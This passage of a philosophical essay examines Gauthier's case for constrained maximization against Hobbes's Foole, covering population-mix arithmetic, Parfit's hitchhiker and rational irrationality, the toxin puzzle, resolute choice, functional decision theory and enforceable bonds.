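Franssen objects mainly to how Gauthier sets up the choice. Gauthier takes the share of constrained maximizers in the population as given and asks which disposition a newcomer should adopt. Franssen thinks the argument therefore applies only to a single rational person entering a population whose members follow fixed rules and do not choose rationally. If two rational people face each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

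The philosopher Howard Sobel introduced Gauthier to this subject. Gauthier recalls that Sobel heard him read a paper, probably in 1965, then sketched a table of payoffs and told him that he was talking about the prisoner's dilemma. Sobel (1993) later asked, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, what happens if other people's dispositions are not fixed independently of one's own. Gauthier has the chooser treat them as fixed. Mintoff finds this odd, because Gauthier says each person must take account of the other's reasoning when choosing whether to keep a covenant, and the same two people are presumably still doing so when they choose their dispositions.

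Under the condition derived above, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constraint pays if more than a third of the population are constrained maximizers. If everyone expects the share to be higher than that, everyone has reason to become one, and the expectation comes true. An expectation that the share will be lower is also self-fulfilling, because it gives everyone reason to be a straightforward maximizer. Rational people could therefore end up in either state. Gauthier calls the choice of a disposition a "heuristic device" and says that what matters is whether having the disposition pays, which gives him a possible reply. But whether it pays also depends on what others are like, so Mintoff thinks the problem returns. It can be rational to be a constrained maximizer, but Gauthier has not shown that it must be, a result close to Skyrms's criticism of the folk theorems.

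A separate problem is that in larger groups it is harder to withhold the benefits of cooperation from cheats alone. A neighbour can refuse to guard a cheat's farm, but it is harder to keep the cheat off a road that others have paid for. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who have agreed not to take steroids. An athlete who suspects one rival of taking them cannot abstain against the honest competitors and dope against the cheat, because he races them all at once. If constrained maximizers had to spend heavily on a system to exclude cheats, they would bear much the same expense that Gauthier wanted to avoid by doing without a sovereign.

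A three-person dilemma of Sobel's partly eases this problem. Two constrained maximizers cooperate and get 3 each, although the third person is a straightforward maximizer who takes advantage of them. If one of the two became a straightforward maximizer, the other would see that cooperating alone brought only 1 and would stop, and all three would get 2. Each of the two therefore does better to remain constrained, even though they have not excluded the third. This works because each can see that the other's cooperation depends on their own. It would not work in a large group where one more defector would not change anyone else's decision to cooperate.

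### Faking it, and telling who is faking

A clever Foole who can pass for a constrained maximizer will not want to be one. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, states the objection that it would be best to appear trustworthy while remaining prudent. Gauthier does not deny that pretence is sometimes rational. He replies that others may be too good at detecting it, or the strain of keeping it up may be too great, and that a person may then do best by actually being honest.

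This is true of some people and not of others. In the evenly mixed population with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constrained maximizers fall for the average cheat 20% of the time. A cheat who was somewhat better than average, and fooled them more than 30% of the time, would do better than they do. Gauthier expects constrained maximizers to work at reading others and at making themselves readable, since they have so much to gain, but cheats have just as good a reason to work at their disguise. The argument therefore gives a poor liar a reason to become trustworthy, but it gives a much weaker one to a skilled liar, which is what the Foole would most like to be.

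Gauthier acknowledged that whether ordinary people can read one another well enough is a question for experiment. In 1993 the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that people who had talked in small groups for half an hour could predict better than chance who would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. This gives some support to translucency, although Gauthier's argument requires more than beating chance.

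Other experiments suggest that people may instead judge others by their own tendencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes work by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes, who let participants decline to play, so that a person had reason to play only if he expected the other to cooperate. Orbell and Dawes found that having this option helped people who intended to cooperate and generally hurt those who intended to defect. Under some conditions, the cooperators did better than the defectors. The researchers' statistical analysis indicated that participants who expected cooperation were relying on their own tendency to cooperate, not on insight into the other person's character.

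Cooperators can therefore prosper without being able to tell who will cooperate. They assume that others are like them and so take up more opportunities, while defectors make the same assumption and stay away. But this works only if defectors stay away, and in Gauthier's model they do not. A constrained maximizer who assumed that everyone was like her would cooperate with every cheat she met as well as every constrained maximizer. Both *p* and *q* would be 1, so their ratio would be 1, and constraint is not advantageous in any population when the ratio is below 2.

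## Whether it is rational to act on a useful disposition

Keeping a particular agreement may be irrational even if Gauthier is right that people who keep their agreements do better because others can recognize them. Once the other party has performed, a trustworthy person already has what that party's trust brought him, and he can break his word without losing it. Parfit (1984) raised this difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* with a story that is now a standard test for theories of rational choice.

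### Parfit's hitchhiker

A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises to pay her a large reward after she drives him home. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying would be worse for him. He knows he would not pay, and he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The driver therefore knows it too, and he spends the night in the desert. He would have done better if he were the sort of person who keeps such promises.

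The Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* gives a later version, in which the traveller is running out of water and will soon die. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces, and he asks for $100 from a cash machine when they reach town. Parfit's driver sees through the traveller because the traveller is a hopeless liar, whereas Ekman relies on his own skill, which is a matter of degree.

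Suppose rescue is worth 1,000 to the traveller, paying costs him 100, and the driver judges correctly with probability *a* whether he would pay. She gives him a lift only if she thinks he would. A traveller who would pay gets a lift with probability *a* and ends with 900, so he can expect 900*a*. One who would not pay gets a lift only if she misjudges him, so he can expect 1,000(1 − *a*). It is better to be a payer if 900*a* is greater than 1,000(1 − *a*), which is true when *a* is above about 53%.

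That is not much better than guessing. Wapner (2024) cites estimates of 70% to 80% for the accuracy of current lie detection, using polygraphs, brain scans and the like. If the driver were right 70% of the time, being a payer would be worth 630 and not being one would be worth 300. But if she charged 900 instead of 100, she would have to be right more than 91% of the time for being a payer to be worth more.

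Once he is in town, the traveller has his 1,000 whatever he does next, so he is 100 better off if he keeps his money, however good the driver is at reading people. He is the second performer in a covenant, and the Foole would tell him not to pay. If he will never see the driver again and nobody else will hear that he didn't pay, he also won't lose anyone's future trust.

### Rational irrationality

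Parfit answers that it would be rational for the traveller to make himself trustworthy, if he could, and irrational for him to pay. He sees no contradiction, because becoming trustworthy and handing over the money are different acts with different effects. The Self-interest Theory, his name for the view that each person has most reason to do what is best for himself, implies that a person should sometimes cause himself to act irrationally later.

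Parfit's main example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The police are fifteen minutes away, and even if the man opens the safe, the robber might kill the whole family to get rid of witnesses. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane. He then says that he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, because it was rational to take the drug but what the man does under its influence is not rational.

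Gauthier replied that the crazy behaviour is itself beneficial, because it convinces the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts*, Parfit therefore supposes that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. If the man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, the burning achieves nothing. But it still results from a disposition that is good for him to have, so on Gauthier's view it is rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

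Parfit's Kate, who is sane and acts freely, is a better model than the drugged man for someone who calmly keeps a promise. She is a writer who thinks that only happiness makes her life go well, but her strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. Because of this desire, she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do that only if she cared less about her books, and then the work would bore her. On her own view, she sometimes acts irrationally because of a desire that it would be irrational to give up.

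Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, traces the disagreement to Gauthier's reliance on the principle that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are her choices. Parfit has no reason to accept this principle, because he judges acts and dispositions separately, by how well each serves the person's interests, and the two judgements can differ. To use the principle against him, Gauthier needs an account of a rational person that does not depend on the benefits of what she does or is. Darwall finds a tension here, because Gauthier's own argument for constraint begins from its benefits.

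### The fatal threat

Parfit also used threats to test Gauthier's view. Two people share a desert island and can read each other perfectly. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even if doing so will kill him. By threatening to blow up the island, he makes the other his slave. The slave can escape only by becoming a threat-ignorer, since nobody who knew that he ignored threats would bother to threaten him. He becomes one, but then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless the former slave hands over a coconut.

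In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later changed his mind, and Parfit follows him through three principles about when it is rational to act on a disposition:

- (A) The person acquired it because he reasonably believed that doing so would make his life go better.
- (B) He still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better.
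- (C) He has reason to believe that having it is making his life go better now.

Gauthier moved from (A) to (B) to handle the coconut case. Once the slave hears the threat, he can no longer believe that becoming a threat-ignorer was good for him, so (B) allows him to give in. Parfit then adds that the slave would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better by lengthening it, so (B) now requires him to refuse to give up the coconut and be blown up. Principle (C) avoids this result but no longer supports keeping promises. The table applies each principle to the traveller in town and to both versions of the threat.

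| | Traveller in town | Fatal threat | Fatal threat, after the disposition has saved his life |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(A)** | pays | refuses and dies | refuses and dies |
| **(B)** | pays | gives up the coconut | refuses and dies |
| **(C)** | keeps his money | gives up the coconut | gives up the coconut |

Being trustworthy helped the traveller while he was talking to the driver. In town it only costs him 100, and he would do better to lose the disposition until he has walked past the cash machine. Parfit allows that people are sometimes negotiating a new agreement just when they have to keep an old one, and then trustworthiness may still benefit them. But they can break some promises quickly and in secret, and (C) gives them no reason to keep those. Gauthier could say that translucent people never get away with this. Parfit answers that Gauthier would then be relying on the old claim that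 honesty is always the best policy, and his argument would add nothing new.

Gauthier might also say that a truly trustworthy person cannot switch off her disposition. Parfit replies that this inability would not make her action rational. If the slave could not bring himself to hand over the coconut, we might not blame him, but he would still be dying for nothing.

Gauthier also argued that people do better if they *believe* his theory than if they believe the Self-interest Theory. At first he relied on the Self-interest Theory itself, reasoning that it is rational to adopt his theory because doing so is in our interest. The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that this cannot work. The two theories conflict, so if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the Self-interest Theory is false, its recommendations don't matter. Gauthier later dropped the Self-interest Theory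 as a premise, but useful beliefs can still be false, as he admitted when he imagined a demon who rewards people for mistaken beliefs about rationality.

### Choosing a whole plan

So far the dispute has been about whether a rational disposition makes the acts it produces rational. Gauthier and his ally Edward McClennen found a more promising approach, in which people choose whole courses of action and judge each act as part of the course they have chosen.

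McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, describes a resolute chooser, who adopts a plan and then carries it out because it is her plan. At the cash machine she prefers to pay, because she is comparing paying as agreed with going back on the agreement, and not simply 900 with 1,000. McClennen concludes that "constrained maximizer" is a misleading name for her, because she always does what she most prefers at the time. Her behaviour then no longer seems paradoxical, but McClennen has to explain why it is rational to have preferences that depend on earlier plans. He answers that such preferences are useful and therefore rational, an inference that Parfit's examples challenge.

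In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) retells Hume's story of two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and the other's a week later. Both would gain by harvesting together. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he does not care about his neighbour, so he gains nothing by returning her help once he has had it. He is a poor liar, and she will help only if he sincerely assures her that he will help in return.

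Gauthier argues that the farmer cannot plan to give a sincere assurance and then break it, though he might do so if he changed his mind. His best available plan is therefore to give the assurance and keep it, and this is his reason to help when the time comes. Similarly, the traveller in the desert can choose between a sincere promise that he keeps, worth 900, and no promise, worth nothing. He cannot plan to make a sincere promise and then break it, which would be worth 1,000.

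The objection is that once he reaches town, he no longer needs to adopt a plan and can simply take the 1,000. Gauthier thinks that anyone who reasons this way misunderstands what reasons are for. If a person's aim is that his life go as well as possible, it is troubling if he does worse by acting successfully on his reasons. But Gauthier admits that no account of reasons can remove this trouble entirely, because people deliberate at different times and their prospects look different at each.

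He also set a limit on which plans to keep. Mintoff explains in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* that it is rational to honour a commitment if one expects one's life to go better than it would have gone with no commitment. The traveller passes this test, since he ends with 900 instead of nothing. MacIntosh draws out the implication that it is never rational to act on an intention if this leaves one worse off than never having had it, or to form an intention to do such an act. This counts against carrying out a failed deterrent threat, which Gauthier had defended in the 1980s. It also lets the slave give up the coconut in the original story.

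The revised story, in which the disposition has already saved his life, is harder. Even if he dies now, he has lived longer than he would have without it, so refusing passes the test. Gauthier has a reply here that he lacked before, because he allows people to change their minds when their situation turns out to be significantly different from what they had reason to expect. The slave did not expect a rescue party, whereas the traveller finds in town exactly what he foresaw in the desert, a cash machine and a debt of 100. This difference is sensible, and it explains why one can admire the traveller, but not the slave, for sticking to his plan. Parfit could still say that Kate also foresees her irrational act, and that foreseeing it does not make it rational.

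### Intending to drink the toxin

Gauthier's argument depends on the claim that nobody can sincerely intend to do what he expects to have no good reason to do. Kavka (1983) had isolated this claim with an invented case in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will be in your account before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

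You seem to have what Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, calls "an excellent reason to intend" to drink, and no reason to drink. Kavka thought that a rational person could not win the money, since she would know that she was not going to drink and so could not intend to. Parfit says the same about his traveller. The traveller cannot decide to pay, even though the decision would get him home, because he knows that he will not pay.

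Gauthier thinks that a rational person can win the million dollars and will then drink the toxin. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so her plan passes his test. Fewer people are likely to find this convincing than to agree that the traveller should pay, although the two cases have the same structure. In both, the benefit depends on an earlier intention, and the act comes too late to secure it. But the traveller owes his life to someone who trusted him, while nobody would be worse off if the toxin were left undrunk. If that is why the traveller ought to pay, his reason is gratitude or fairness, whereas the Foole asked for a reason of self-interest.

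Kavka infers that a rational person who has no reason to drink cannot get the money, whereas Gauthier infers that she must have a reason to drink, because otherwise she could not get it. The difficulty of forming the intention does not settle who is right, because what people can intend depends on what they *believe* they will have reason to do, and those beliefs may be mistaken. Parfit suggests that someone who needed such a false belief might pay a hypnotist to give it to him and to make him forget the visit.

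### Outcomes that nobody could improve on

Gauthier eventually gave up the idea that had caused the trouble, which he called the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing" (quoted in Hurley's *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected writings). Uzan-Milofsky reports that from 1993 Gauthier stopped defending *Morals by Agreement* point by point and dropped the language of maximizing in favour of McClennen's resoluteness. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), Gauthier argues that rational people who interact should aim at a Pareto-optimal outcome, one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. They should cooperate to bring about an outcome they have agreed on rather than look for the best reply to what others do.

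This explains what is wrong when neither neighbour guards the other's farm, since both could have done better, but it does not explain what is wrong with the Foole. If the first neighbour stands guard and the second then breaks his word, the second gets 2 and the first loses 1. That outcome is also Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped the first neighbour would leave the second with less than 2. The outcome where the traveller keeps his money is Pareto-optimal too, since the driver can gain only what the traveller loses. The case against the second neighbour and the traveller has to come from the agreement, and the Foole asks why an agreement should give him any reason to act once he has benefited from it.

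As Hurley presents him, Gauthier answers by comparing promise-keeping to friendship. A true friend treats her friends' needs as reasons to act, and someone who helped others only when it benefited her would not have such friendships or what they bring. Likewise, only people who treat a promise as a reason in itself can enjoy the benefits of living among people who keep their promises. That is plausible about friendship, but it is again an argument for *being* a certain kind of person. Uzan-Milofsky thinks the argument would not move most people to act against their own interest. She adds that Gauthier assumes the morality he set out to derive, because he builds impartiality into his idea of a fully rational person.

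### Deciding as the driver predicts

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) defend paying the driver without appealing to dispositions, promises or plans. They begin with the two leading theories of rational choice and find that the traveller keeps his money under both. Under causal decision theory, he compares what each act would cause, and paying would only cause him to lose 100. Under evidential decision theory, he asks which act would be the best news. He already knows that he is safe, so learning that he had paid would be bad news.

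In functional decision theory, a person regards his choice as the output of a fixed procedure that, like a mathematical function, takes in his situation and returns an act. He asks which output would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. The driver's prediction depends on it because she has to work out what he would decide in town. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both add 6,288 and 1,048 correctly, they show the same number, although neither affects the other.

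The traveller at the cash machine therefore compares a procedure that returns "pay" with one that returns "keep the money", rather than comparing 900 with 1,000. If the driver is right 99% of the time, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the expected values in the earlier example are 891 for paying and 10 for keeping the money, so he pays, even if he had not resolved to do so beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it would be rational to bind oneself in advance, it is rational to act as though one had, and that people who do so get more of what they want.

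Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to reason from mathematical falsehoods, which leaves a large gap in their account. If a procedure returns "pay" in a given situation, it does so as a matter of logic, just as a sum has only one answer. Asking what would happen if it returned something else therefore means supposing a mathematical falsehood. They regard this as a technical problem, since mathematicians reason well enough about statements that may turn out to be impossible.

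The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, thinks the problem is more fundamental. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, and that nobody will ever blackmail you again. On Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose to avoid it. Your position is much like that of the slave with the coconut.

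Schwarz also questions whether people who follow the theory really do better. Among travellers who have reached town, those who keep their money are 100 richer. Those who would pay do better only if one also counts the travellers left in the desert. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count them when asking how to design a successful agent, but he does not think this shows what an agent should do once he is in town. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Parfit and Gauthier had the same disagreement, and the calculators do not resolve it. They make it clearer how a prediction can match a decision that has not happened yet, but the traveller still cannot lose his rescue by refusing to pay.

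Schwarz suggests changing what people care about. If the traveller is grateful enough that repaying the driver is worth more than 100 to him, he will pay on any of these theories. Evolution and upbringing may well have made most people trustworthy in this way. But the Foole asks about someone who, all things considered, would gain by not paying.

### Bonds and enforcers

If the traveller has a watch worth 150 to him, he can get his lift more simply by giving it to the driver to hold until he pays. Once in town, he ends with 900 if he pays and 850 if he refuses and loses the watch. He therefore pays, and the driver can be sure of this without looking at his face. An enforceable contract with a penalty of 150 would work as well, and Hobbes's sovereign provides such penalties for everyone.

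McClennen describes a prisoner's dilemma with an enforcer. The players announce their choices to the enforcer and may revise them after hearing each other's. The enforcer carries out the choices only when both players stand by their latest announcements. Neither can exploit the other, so each does best by cooperating. McClennen remarks that a constrained maximizer in this game is only a straightforward maximizer "in a more effective guise".

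Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one has to foresee the need for outside commitments and often has to pay for them, and a man dying in the desert may have no watch to pledge and no lawyer. Such commitments also leave the Foole's principle unchanged. If the watch were worth only 60, the traveller would end with 940 by abandoning it and 900 by paying. The Foole would tell him to pay when the watch is worth 150 and to refuse when it is worth 60, for the same reason in both cases.
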